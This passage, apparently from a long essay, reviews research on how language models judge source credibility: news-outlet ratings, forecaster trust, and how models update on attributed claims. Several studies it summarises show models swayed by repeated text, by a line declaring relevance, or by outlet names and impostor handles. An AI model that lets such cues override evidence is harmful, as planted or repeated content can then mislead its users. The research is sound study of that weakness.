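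The first study used materials from Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022), *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*. They showed 10,195 people in 24 countries grand but meaningless New-Age statements, such as one about exploring "the cosmos itself as an interface between faith and empathy", and attributed each to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader. People found the statements more credible when they were attributed to the scientist. Among the 301 participants Guan used for comparison, the difference was 0.64 points on a seven-point scale. Hoogeveen and colleagues found a similar preference for science in trust ratings from 143 countries.

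Guan had each model rate the statements both as itself and while playing the individual participants, giving twelve conditions. The models favoured the spiritual leader in ten of them and showed no clear preference in the other two. Guan then replaced the New-Age vocabulary with terms such as "entropy" and "decoherence" but kept the sentence structure. The models now favoured the scientist in ten conditions, mainly because their ratings of the spiritual leader fell. Sonnet rated the two speakers equally when answering as itself, and Llama still slightly preferred the spiritual leader.

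Guan used only two New-Age statements and two physics statements, each with two possible speakers, so a model answering as itself received eight different prompts, however many times Guan repeated them. Qwen preferred the spiritual leader on the New-Age statements by 4.6 points because it gave the physicist the lowest possible rating every time. The results show that models can reverse the human preference, but not how often they would with other statements.

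It is also unclear which preference is better. A physicist has no special knowledge of faith and empathy, so the models limited the physicist's authority more carefully than people did. But the statements have no content that could be true or false, so nobody's expertise should make them credible. The physics versions are a fairer test of knowledge, because a model that understands the terms can recognize that the sentences are meaningless. Most of the models still found them more credible when they were attributed to a physicist.

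### When an expert admits ignorance

Guan's second study used data from the psychologists Telli Davoodi and Tania Lombrozo, who asked people about scientific and religious beliefs they held without knowing how or why they were true. Participants imagined a trusted expert who shared the belief but said "It's unknown" or "It's a mystery" about its explanation. On a seven-point scale, people's confidence in religious beliefs fell by 0.61 after either answer. Their confidence in scientific beliefs fell by 1.00 after "unknown" and 1.13 after "mystery".

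The models played these same participants and started with similar levels of confidence. After "mystery", their confidence in scientific beliefs fell by 1.01 to 1.58 points, but their confidence in religious beliefs hardly changed (−0.25 to +0.09). One explanation is that religious writers often describe mystery as part of faith, while scientific writers treat it as a gap to fill. Readers would therefore expect a religious expert to call something a mystery, so the statement is little evidence against the belief. But the models were supposed to predict how particular people would respond, and those people did become less confident.

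When the models answered as themselves, their confidence in the religious beliefs started between 2.1 and 3.4, so it had little room to fall. That version is therefore weaker evidence of how they treat the expert's answer.

### The village with two forecasters

The third study removed job titles. Guan invented a village called Harrow, where two men, Oren and Teo, predict each week what the river will do, such as whether the ford will be too deep to cross. Each prompt included a log of 20 weeks in which one man was right 18 times and the other 10 times, no better than a coin toss. One of the men then explained a local event. For example, he attributed the summer fever either to goat pens or to the spirits of a burial ground. There were eight such pairs of explanations, and the model rated how likely each explanation was from 0 to 100.

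The table shows how many points higher the rating was when the better forecaster endorsed a claim than when the worse one did. In the last two columns, the prompt told the model that it had always lived in Harrow, where everyone knew that spirits existed.

| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes | Natural causes, spirits exist | Spiritual causes, spirits exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
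| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 26.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

For a new forecast that starts at even odds, a reader who took the forecasters' records at face value would give a probability of 0.90 if the better forecaster endorsed it and 0.50 if the worse one did, a difference of 40 points. Sonnet and Qwen came close to this. Five of the six models also trusted the better forecaster substantially more about natural causes, but none of the six did so about spirits.

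### A fault or a sensible limit?

Part of the gap follows from the updating rule. The models rated spiritual explanations at 7 or less when nobody had endorsed them. A report strong enough to raise a natural explanation from 40% to 65% multiplies its odds by about 2.8, and the same report would raise a 4% claim to only about 10%. So a model could give the forecaster's reports equal weight on both subjects and still change its ratings by very different amounts. This may explain all of Qwen's gap, because the gap disappeared when the prompt made spirits believable. A large gap remained in Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5, so they probably also treated the forecaster's record on the river as irrelevant to spirits. However, the prompt that made spirits believable also cast the model as a villager, so the models may have been acting out a believer's views.

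Treating the forecasting record as irrelevant to claims about spirits is sensible. Historians ask whether a witness was in a position to know, and a man who predicts river levels well has not shown that he has access to the spirits of a burial ground. The transfer to natural causes may be more questionable, even though it looks like success, because forecasting floods well is weak evidence of knowing why a bell cracked or why a neighbour's hens stopped laying. Some transfer is reasonable, since the better forecaster may be more observant, but 20 or 30 points seems high. Preschoolers in Koenig and Jaswal's experiment did not extend a dog expert's authority to unfamiliar tools.

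Guan also varied how the better forecaster explained his success. When he credited a river spirit instead of a marked post in the water, his advantage on questions about natural causes shrank in every model that had given him one, from 22.9 points to 7.9 in Sonnet. This is also defensible, because the questions are about causes and he seems to be wrong about the cause of his own success, though his record is just as good. GPT-5 went further and trusted him slightly less than the man who did no better than chance, which is hard to justify.

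In the version where spirits exist, crediting the river spirit should increase the better forecaster's advantage on spiritual causes, because it suggests that a spirit really tells him things. Only Sonnet clearly responded this way, with an advantage of 14.4 points when he credited the spirit and 3.0 when he credited the post.

DeepSeek-V3 is the clearest example of a model trusting a speaker too much. In an additional test, it rated religious claims about the real world, such as that God answers prayer, 31.5 points higher when the better river forecaster endorsed them. A record of forecasting river levels could not justify an increase anywhere near that large, though the exact figure is uncertain because Guan collected only one response to each of these prompts.

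Because the study contrasts natural explanations with spiritual ones, it can't fully distinguish a model that limits a speaker's expertise to his subject from one that distrusts the supernatural in general. A test on ordinary subjects would separate the two better. One villager could have a good record on the river and another on the price of wool, and both could make claims about floods, wool and inheritance law. A model that limited expertise sensibly would favour each villager on his own subject and show little preference between them on inheritance law.

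## Which sources do models rate highly, and which do they follow?

In Guan's village, the models had a log of each forecaster's record. A model that searches the web usually has only the name of a source, such as a newspaper, a government agency or a stranger on social media, and must rely on what it associates with that name. Researchers study these associations by asking models to rate sources, or by giving them conflicting claims from different sources and checking which claim they repeat. The two methods can give different results, as they did in the SMeL Test.

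### Ratings of news outlets

In 2023, *Large language models can rate news outlet credibility* reported a rank correlation of 0.54 between ChatGPT's ratings of news outlets and those of human experts. If both sets of ratings are roughly bell-shaped, ChatGPT would put two randomly chosen outlets in the experts' order about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study grew into *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023), an audit of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. *Brand-as-Memory* describes those models' agreement with experts as only moderate. Larger models more often declined to rate an outlet because they had too little information (Yang and Menczer, 2024 version), which is the right response when the outlet is obscure.

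In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the text of 2,286 English-language news homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable. The models included GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, all well behind the best models of late 2026. The researchers compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites on editorial standards, transparency and accuracy.

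The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites but did worse on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini called 32% of the reliable sites unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. Nearly half of the sites in the sample were unreliable, and these errors could be more serious in use if unreliable sites are rarer there. If only one site in ten were unreliable, about three-quarters of the sites that Llama 4 Maverick flagged would be reliable, even if it caught every unreliable one.

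Loru and colleagues also compared the models with Media Bias/Fact Check on 916 of the sites. The models often matched more than 90% of its verdicts on high- or low-credibility sites. They disagreed with one another about medium-credibility sites, most of which GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick labelled unreliable.

Among outlets that NewsGuard considers reliable, the models also wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suggest that extremist rhetoric and misinformation often appear together in training text, so the models treat ordinary conservative journalism as suspect when it shares some of that vocabulary. A model that knew little about an outlet might also judge it by the average quality of sites with similar politics. That could be a reasonable guess, but it would penalise a careful conservative newspaper for what other sites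 publish.

### How do models reach these verdicts?

The prompt, printed in *Decoding AI Judgment*, an early version of the paper, told the models to judge "solely on the contents of the webpage". Yet the models did nearly as well without the page. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 with only the web address and 0.86 with the homepage on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that counts both false alarms and misses. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 with the address and 0.79 with the homepage. The models had therefore already learned much of what they needed in training.

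Each model also listed keywords to justify its verdict. For reliable sites, these included "local news" and terms for neutrality and transparency. For unreliable ones, they included "conspiracy", "deep state" and the names of Trump and Biden. The keywords describing the sites' coverage were much the same for both groups, so the models seem to associate reliability more with how a site presents the news than with its subjects. But a model that recognised an outlet by name could produce suitable keywords afterwards, so the lists are weak evidence of how it reached its verdict.

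Loru and colleagues then had Gemini 2.0 Flash and 50 Italian volunteers follow the same procedure. Each chose and ranked five criteria from a list of six, looked at a homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. On the 27 Italian outlets that both assessed, the volunteers' verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. Gemini identified all the unreliable outlets but wrongly rejected many reliable ones. Both Gemini and the volunteers usually ranked factual accuracy first. Gemini also put transparency about ownership among its top three criteria, while the volunteers often put it last and gave more weight to professional writing and the absence of manipulative language.

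The experiments show that models depend heavily on what they already associate with an outlet. Loru and colleagues conclude that the models replace reasoning with statistical association, and they call the resulting illusion of knowledge "epistemia". It is less clear that this dependence is a defect. Wineburg and McGrew's fact-checkers left an unfamiliar site to find out what others said about it, and a model trained on a lot of text about an outlet may already have that information. The volunteers, who reasoned from the page in front of them, did no better than chance. Relying on reputation does fail for new outlets, good outlets with bad reputations, and impostors using a trusted name.

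### Can experts provide the standard?

In 2023, Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings of news sites and found that they generally correlated highly with one another. This is good evidence that the ratings don't just reflect one organisation's whim. A critic could object that NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check are contested, so a model that disagrees with them may be right, but the correlation between expert ratings makes large disagreements hard to defend.

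The experts could agree and still be wrong, because they may share the same errors. Raters who use similar criteria and have similar political views are not fully independent, and a slant they all share would leave their correlations high. Correlation also measures only how raters order outlets, so two raters could rank every outlet identically and still disagree about how many are reliable. This matters when models must answer "reliable" or "unreliable". And a high correlation across thousands of sites can come mostly from the difference between hoax sites and major newspapers, even if the raters disagree about outlets in the middle.

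A single rating also covers every subject an outlet reports on, and NewsGuard gives credit for practices such as correcting errors, which are only indirectly related to how often a given kind of claim is true. Finally, models may have learned the ratings from the web. In that case, their agreement with the raters would partly result from copying and would not be independent support for either.

### Relevance before references

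Early research on what models follow left out sources. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web passages that gave opposite answers to disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no", without web addresses, and told it to answer from the text alone. A passage's win rate was how often the model gave that passage's answer across many such pairings. The models, which included Llama 2 Chat, GPT-4 and Claude Instant, are now mainly of historical interest.

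The researchers then edited the passages and compared each edit's effect with that of adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective either did not help or made the passage less persuasive. Adding a line at the top saying that the text was about the question raised the passage's win rate substantially.

It is sensible to look for relevance, but a line saying that a passage is relevant adds no evidence, and anyone who wants to influence a model can write one. The models that were compared with human fact-checkers did give higher ratings to references and an objective tone, but they were rating credibility, not answering a question. When Wan and colleagues asked their own models to rate how convincing each passage was, the ratings had little relation to the win rates.

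### Government first, then newspapers

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, added the sources. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, all at least a generation behind the best models of late 2026. To keep the models from relying on what they already knew, they used 373 invented people, places, organisations and other entities. For each one, they took a fact such as a date of birth and created equally plausible alternatives, which gave 7,440 conflicts.

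The sources were invented too. Newspapers had names such as "The [town] Herald", with a fictional town, and government bodies had names such as "Civil Registry of [town]". The other sources were social media users, such as @GrantedMortal7505, and people with common American names. The model read two small tables that differed in one fact and chose answer A or B. The researchers calculated:

source preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, without sources)

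If a model gives answer A a probability of 55% without sources, and 70% when A comes from a government registry and answer B from a social media user, its preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the 55% removes any tendency to favour A for other reasons. The researchers presented every conflict in both orders and averaged the results.

Every model preferred a claim with a source to one marked "No source available". Eleven of the 13 preferred both government bodies and newspapers to both named people and social media users. Overall, the models ranked government bodies first, newspapers second, and individuals last, rating named people and social media users almost equally. No model preferred one type of source to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

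This order is reasonable for these questions, because the government body was often the one that would hold the record, as a civil registry would for a date of birth. The result doesn't show that the models would, or should, trust a government about its own failures. Schuster and colleagues say that no order is right in every context, and point out that Hovland and Weiss's readers trusted Oppenheimer, an individual, over Pravda, a newspaper.

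All the models also tended to follow newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. Under the updating rule, this helps only if accurate sources attract more readers, and a large following is poor evidence that an account's owner knows a stranger's date of birth. Personal characteristics had much weaker effects. Most models slightly preferred people with academic titles, older people and women, whereas earlier research found that people tend to give men more credibility.

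The researchers also asked the models directly which source was more credible, without presenting a conflict between the sources. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated preference was in the same direction as its behaviour and significantly stronger. In 38, the model significantly preferred one source when asked and the other when choosing an answer. A model's stated preference is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to which source it will follow.

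Most of the models chose between two equally plausible claims with no sources, although they had no reason to prefer either. When the researchers offered "Can't be answered" as a third option, OLMo-2 32B gave it a probability of 0.2%, and only Qwen2.5 32B gave it more than 50%. Offering this option did not change most models' order of preference.

### Saying it twice

Repetition could reverse that order. Schuster and colleagues paired a government body's version of a fact with a conflicting version from social media users, and gave the users' version extra support in one of three ways. They measured how far the models' preferences changed from the ordinary comparison, with one table on each side.

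| Support for the social media version | Average change in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One table, with two users named as its source | 6.2 |
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 |
| The same user's table, shown twice | 30.0 |

Every model favoured the social media version when its table appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same user. The models still favoured the government version when two users shared a single table. The number of times the text appeared mattered far more than the number of people behind it, though the number of people should matter more.

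Models that had preferred an attributed claim to an unattributed one mostly switched when the unattributed claim appeared twice. Repetition also makes statements seem truer to people, which is known as the illusory truth effect. Schuster and colleagues cite research in which repetition overrode people's judgement of the source.

The researchers told the models to identify which sources supported each answer, assess their credibility and ignore "simple repetition". This helped, but in most cases it did not fully restore the original order. Fine-tuning combined with a prompt removed most of the effect of repetition in one small model.

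The test may exaggerate the problem. The models had to answer with a single symbol, without reasoning first, and in the SMeL Test reasoning greatly reduced errors on contradictions. A search system could also delete identical tables before the model reads them, as the researchers acknowledge. But copies on the web often differ in wording, like the Cureus article that repeated the bixonimania preprints, and deleting every similar document would also remove independent sources that agree. Nobody seems to have run this test on the best models of late 2026.

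### Users against documents

A model in ordinary use may also have to choose between the user and a document. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared these two sources in 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, using questions on common sense and school mathematics. Before each question, the prompt could include a statement from the user, one from a document, both or neither, and each statement could be right or wrong.

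The researchers estimated how much a correct statement from each source raised the odds of a correct answer. For GPT-4o mini on the common-sense questions, a correct user statement multiplied the odds by about 12 and a correct document by about 18, a ratio of 0.66. A ratio below 1 means the model relies more on documents. Across two sets of questions, 39 of the 54 ratios were below 1. The average was 0.895, so the preference for documents was common but usually modest.

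Training after pretraining strengthened the preference for documents. In the Llama family, the average ratio fell from 1.19 in pretrained models to 0.85 in instruction-tuned ones. Li and colleagues suggest that this later training may reward reliance on authoritative sources. Qwen3 models also favoured documents slightly more when they reasoned before answering.

This trust made the models easier to mislead. In one comparison, they kept a correct answer 41% of the time when a user contradicted it, but only 31% of the time when a document did. They adopted correct statements from either source about 90% of the time. Most models accepted outside information too readily, whether it was right or wrong.

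The preference depended on the wording. When the statements simply gave an answer, the average ratio was about 0.85 on both sets of questions. When they discussed the question in more detail, it rose to 0.97 on common sense and 0.99 on mathematics, so the label hardly mattered. That may be reasonable, because the label "document" is weak evidence of reliability. Anyone can write a document, and a user may be the best source on their own life. Neither documents nor users had any special authority on the questions in this test.

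### When the outlet outweighs the article

Tests with invented sources can show how models treat a type of source, but not how they treat a specific outlet such as the New York Times. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* tested twelve models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Phi-4, using the names of real news outlets, scientific journals and online shops. In one test, a model saw two news stories with the same meaning, attributed to different outlets, and had to choose the one with higher journalistic standards. Larger models had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the outlets similarly.

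Choosing the better-known outlet is a reasonable way to separate two equivalent stories, especially when the question is about standards. In some cases, the models' preferences also depended on the subject. When models recommended readings for a seminar, they chose papers labelled as coming from the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time on medical subjects but 19% on computer vision. They chose Best Buy, an electronics retailer, in 97% of its comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. However, they sometimes favoured prestigious general journals over specialised venues.

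The models were less consistent about credentials. Some preferred accounts with more followers and others preferred those with fewer, and GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favour fewer when asked directly but more when choosing between articles. Models also responded differently to an outlet's age depending on whether the prompt gave the number of years or the founding date. They also had trouble recognising the same source under another name. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but 53% under its handle on the social network X. An impostor could exploit this by choosing a handle that looks more like the outlet's name than the real handle does.

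The strongest evidence that a source can outweigh content comes from an experiment with articles from AllSides, a site that presents left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about the same event. For each of 3,855 events, models chose one of three articles, sometimes with the outlets' names hidden or swapped. Most models preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets, and they became more likely to choose a right-leaning article when it carried the name of one of those outlets. Smaller models had weaker preferences. An auditor who finds that a model mostly chooses left-leaning articles could therefore easily mistake a preference for certain outlets for a preference for their views.

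Telling the models not to favour any particular outlet did little to reduce the preference, and sometimes increased it. But when the models chose a seller on Amazon, they did follow instructions about what to look for. When told to prioritise price, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48%. Models may be better at applying a named criterion than at ignoring an association.

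The experiment shows that a publisher's name in the context can have a large effect on which article a model chooses, but not that a model would accept a false claim because it appeared under a respected name. Famous names in Slocum and colleagues' training documents had almost no effect. Those names differed both in appearing during training rather than in context and in belonging to people and institutions mentioned in the text, not to its publisher.

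### Inside a model that reads newspapers

*Brand-as-Memory* found a similar difference between publishers and names in the text. It tested vision-language models, mainly Qwen2.5-VL-7B (a small model from early 2025), on images of news articles. The researchers changed the masthead (the newspaper's title at the top of the page), asked "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?", and measured the log-odds of "yes" against "no".

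The log-odds ranged from +6.32 for the New York Times, a probability of about 99.8%, to −4.59 for the National Enquirer, about 1%. Some of this range may come from page design, because the four more trusted titles had a broadsheet layout and the other four had a tabloid one. But within the tabloid layout, the Daily Mail scored 6 points higher than the Enquirer. A newspaper's logo had a similar effect when its name did not appear as text.

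The researchers then wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One cited named people and public records, while the other used anonymous sources and sensational language. The poorly sourced version scored +1.58 under a trusted title, and the well-sourced version scored −1.00 under a distrusted one. The title had about 1.8 times as much effect as the sourcing. When asked separately whether the article cited specific sources, the model could tell the two versions apart, and the title hardly affected its answers.

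The researchers call this deference to the outlet over the evidence. But they mainly ask models whether the *source* is credible, and one weak article doesn't make a good newspaper a bad one. A careful reader would therefore also give the outlet somewhat more weight than the article's sourcing. Asking whether the article's claim was true would test deference better.

The web address also outweighed the sourcing in four of the seven models tested, and the title outweighed it in five. The author's name and an authority cited in the text did not outweigh it in any model. This fits the suggestion that models learn to discount names that anyone can write into a document, although here the models were reading the documents, not training on them.

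The researchers looked for where the judgement forms among the model's 28 layers, the successive steps in which it processes its input. A simple probe could separate trusted titles from distrusted ones at every layer, but it might only have learned to recognise the eight names. They therefore trained a probe to predict the credibility score and tested it on an outlet it had not seen. This probe worked best at layer 19.

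A probe shows only that information is present, so they also used activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. They took the activity at the last position of the input, where the model produces its answer, from an article under the Daily Mail title and inserted it while the model processed the same article under the National Enquirer title. This had almost no effect in the first 60% of the layers. At layer 19 it moved the score 37% of the way to the Daily Mail's, and later layers carried nearly all of the difference. The effect began at about the same relative depth in InternVL3-8B, a model from a different family.

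This is good evidence that information about the outlet begins to influence the answer at around layer 19. But the researchers patched only the last position, so the result doesn't establish where the model stores an outlet's reputation. The model could have recognised the outlet earlier and held that information elsewhere, such as at the position of the masthead.

In the last test, the researchers changed the judgement directly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into simpler components, to find a component associated with low credibility. Adding this component while the model processed a New York Times article lowered the score by 3.63. Adding it for all four trusted titles reduced the gap between trusted and distrusted titles by 41%, while the model kept 75% of its sensitivity to sourcing. The component also affected seven outlets that the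 researchers had not used to find it, though less strongly.

So the component influences the model's answer and isn't tied to particular names. It is a crude control, because it lowers every outlet's standing and cannot correct a single mistaken reputation. For example, the model rated the Daily Mail above the Daily Mirror, contrary to Media Bias/Fact Check. A one-sentence instruction to judge the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the gap by 89%, more than twice as much. The researchers also tested only how the model answers a question about credibility. To learn whether the same component affects which source's facts a model repeats, they could give it two newspapers with conflicting figures, add the component to one of them, and see whether the model switches to the other's figure.

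## Do models change their answers by the right amount?

A model can rank its sources in the right order and still trust all of them too much. Suppose one source answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, another does so 60% of the time, and yes and no start out equally likely. The updating rule then gives the better source's answer a probability of 0.90 and the worse source's answer 0.60. A model that assigns 0.99 and 0.95 ranks the two correctly, but 40 of every 100 claims it accepts from the worse source will be false, while a probability of 0.95 implies only five.

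Calibrated trust means changing an estimate by as much as the source's reliability warrants. If a model does this, about 60% of the claims to which it assigns a probability of 0.60 will be true. Tests in which two sources contradict each other, such as a civil registry and a social media user, can't measure this, because a model can pass them just by ranking the sources correctly. With only one source, the model's estimate has to reflect how reliable that source is.

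In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) ran an early test on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both now long out of date. The models were given science questions along with evidence attributed either to an authoritative source or to an anonymous post or private individual. They stated higher confidence when the source was authoritative, but their answers were not reliably more accurate. Evidence about a different question should have changed nothing, but it cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's average confidence on the science questions from 0.85 to 0.71 and its accuracy from 67% to 53%.

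### Learn2Discern

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in about 670,000 trials, using real news outlets. All the questions in their benchmark, Learn2Discern, which appeared in July 2026, have numeric answers. Some cover trivia, common-sense facts and queries that people had typed into search engines. Others ask for old American survey results or World Bank statistics, such as Haiti's ratio of teachers to pupils in 1984, which models are unlikely to have memorised.

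The researchers chose 132 news sites so that reliability and popularity varied independently, with 22 sites for each combination of two levels of reliability and three of popularity. The reliability scores come from Lin and colleagues (2023), who combined several sets of expert ratings.

In each trial, the model first answers a question. The researchers then tell it that a named outlet "said the answer is" a certain figure, and ask what it thinks now. The outlet's figure is the true answer multiplied by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3, and any outlet can be paired with any multiplier.

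Ashkinaze and colleagues propose three axioms for how a model should respond:

- **Source discernment:** it should change its answer more for a more reliable source.
- **Truth discernment:** it should change its answer more when the claim would bring it closer to the truth.
- **Correct defence:** if its first answer was right, it should keep it when a source contradicts it.

They turn these into measurements as follows, where P₁ and P₂ are the model's first and second answers, C is the outlet's claim and T is the truth:

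update size Δ = |P₁ − P₂|

improvement I = |P₁ − T| − |C − T|

source discernment = ρ(Δ, source reliability)

truth discernment = ρ(Δ, I)

correct defence = 1 − P(P₂ ≠ P₁, given that P₁ = T and C ≠ T)

Here ρ is a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the order of the values. A score of 0 means the two quantities are unrelated.

### One trial by hand

Suppose the model is asked how many countries there are in Africa, and its first answer is 50. The correct answer is 54. An outlet then claims there are 27, half the true figure. The improvement is |50 − 54| − |27 − 54| = 4 − 27 = −23, so accepting the claim would make the answer much worse. If the model changes its answer to 45, its update size is 5.

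Suppose the outlet had said 54 instead. The improvement would be 4, and a model that fully accepted the claim would have an update size of 4. This model fully accepts the true claim and moves only about a fifth of the way towards the false one, but by this formula it updated more for the false claim.

False claims can lie much further from the first answer than true ones do. A model that moved halfway towards all five possible claims about Africa would have a truth discernment of −1 on this question, even though it treated every claim alike. When the first answer is far from the truth, the score can be biased upwards instead. A score of zero is therefore not quite neutral, and small differences in truth discernment mean little.

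### Almost no difference between good and bad outlets

These are the results for seven of the 13 models:

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.04 | −0.07 | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 83% |
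| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |

No model's source discernment was above 0.06. This correlation could miss a real effect, because it mixes questions with small and huge numerical answers, and the size of the answer affects the size of the update. But the researchers also compared pairs of trials with the same question and claim, where only the outlet differed. Counting ties as half, every model updated more for the more reliable outlet in only 51% or 52% of these pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

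The main finding is that the outlet's name hardly affected how much models changed their answers. Overall, update size had a correlation of 0.03 with the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models treat popularity as a proxy for trustworthiness. They may be right, but even the correlation with popularity is tiny.

The models' first answers were right in 36.5% of trials, and they kept those answers about three-quarters of the time. When they started with a wrong answer and changed it, they moved away from the truth slightly more often (22.1% of all trials) than towards it (21.3%). These trials are a harsher test than the web, because only one of the five multipliers produces a true claim, whichever outlet makes it.

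Newer models were better than older ones at judging claims (truth discernment) in all four comparisons, and larger models were better than smaller ones in three of four. Source discernment showed no such trend. GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-4o mini, but GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that better reasoning helps a model check a claim against information it already has, while judging an outlet requires information about that outlet, which training may not supply.

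The results by subject fit this explanation. After seeing outside information, a model made more good changes relative to bad ones on question sets where its first answers were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.58.

### Misjudging a source and ignoring one's own judgement

A model could fail to favour reliable outlets because it can't identify them, or because it can but doesn't use that information when answering. To distinguish these causes, Ashkinaze and colleagues prompted models to rate the outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 before giving their second answer.

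The models' ratings of the outlets had a correlation of 0.41 with the expert scores, so they were informative but wrong for many outlets. The researchers then tested whether the models followed their own ratings, and found that update size had a correlation of 0.46 with the model's rating, compared with 0.089 with the expert score under the same prompt. The researchers describe the ratings as moderately accurate and conclude that the models' failure to apply them is substantial.

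The correlation of 0.46 between ratings and updates is hard to interpret. The models read the claim before rating the outlet, so an absurd number in the claim could have lowered both the rating and the update. If the ratings had depended only on the outlet, expert scores and updates would have correlated at roughly 0.41 × 0.46, or 0.19. The actual correlation was less than half that, which suggests that the ratings did vary with the claim. But even a perfect reasoner would not reach a correlation of 1, because the right update also depends on how far the claim is from the reasoner's initial estimate and how sure the reasoner was of that estimate.

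### What the scores can't show

Learn2Discern measures whether a model updates more on more reliable testimony, but not whether the updates are the right size. A model that moved 1% of the way towards a hoax site's figure and 2% of the way towards Reuters's could have excellent source discernment and still trust Reuters far too little. So a high score would not be evidence that a model is well calibrated, although a low score is evidence of poor calibration.

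A single number is also a crude measure of belief. In another of the researchers' examples, a model correctly answers that New York State has 62 counties and a source says 72. A sensible reader might still give 62 a probability of 0.8 if the source is poor and 0.6 if it is good. The reader would answer 62 in both cases, so the update size would be zero. Averaging the two figures to get 67 would count as an update, but the answer would certainly be wrong. Averaging makes more sense for a survey percentage, which the reader could only estimate.

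The axiom of correct defence requires something no reasoner can do reliably. A model that guesses 62 with little confidence should usually give way when a good source says 72, even if 62 is right. In a survey, 299 American chatbot users agreed strongly with all three axioms, with average ratings between 7.6 and 8.1 out of 9. But the survey showed them which answer was correct, information the model doesn't have.

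The trials also give the model little reason to believe that an outlet gave the figure attributed to it. The model sees only one line making the attribution, with no article, author or date. The researchers tested whether this mattered with GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini, either by telling the models that a web search had verified the statement or by presenting it as a search result. Source discernment stayed between 0.00 and 0.04. A harder problem is that an outlet with poor political coverage may still be able to copy a number from an encyclopedia, so its rating is a weaker guide to its accuracy on these questions than on news.

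GPT-5 is the newest OpenAI model in the study, and the only Claude model is from 2024, so the results may not hold for the best models of late 2026.

### A professor, a friend and a dog

Multiple-choice questions let researchers check whether a model updates by the right amount, because the updating rule gives the exact effect that a source of known accuracy should have.

Guo and colleagues gave 800 questions to each of three small models, Qwen 3.5-2B, Gemma 4-E2B and SmolLM3-3B. For each question, the researchers picked one of the four options, right or wrong, and estimated how likely the model was to choose it by asking the question hundreds of times. They then repeated this with a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". Other versions of the hint attributed the opinion to the user's friend or dog.

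On average, a given source added a roughly constant amount to an option's log-odds if the model had chosen that option between 10% and 90% of the time. The other three options kept about the same proportions to one another. These results match the updating rule.

Both models gave the dog's opinion too much weight. It added an average of 2.40 to the log-odds in Qwen and 2.08 in Gemma, and the friend's opinion added about as much. The professor's added 3.86 and 3.42. A shift of 2.40 multiplies the odds by 11, which would be the correct response to a source that gets 79% of four-option questions right. Guessing would get 25% right. On the same calculation, Qwen treated the professor as being right 94% of the time.

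The models also followed hints much more on some questions than on others. If a source is equally good on every question, its hints should have the same effect on each. The dog's hints tended to have the most influence on the same questions as the friend's, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89.

Qwen wrote in one of its reasoning traces, "I must trust the Dog's intuition." This is some evidence against a more generous reading, in which the models took the line as the user's way of passing on the answer because nobody seriously reports a dog's view on an exam question.

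### Sources that are always wrong

The next test removed the ambiguity by stating the accuracy outright. The prompt told the model that an independent predictor was correct with a given probability and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random. The table shows how much its prediction should have added to the log-odds and how much it did:

| Stated accuracy | Correct shift | Gemma 4-E2B | Qwen 3.5-2B |
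|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | minus infinity | 1.72 | 2.00 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 1.52 | 2.53 |
| 25% | 0 | 1.59 | 2.70 |
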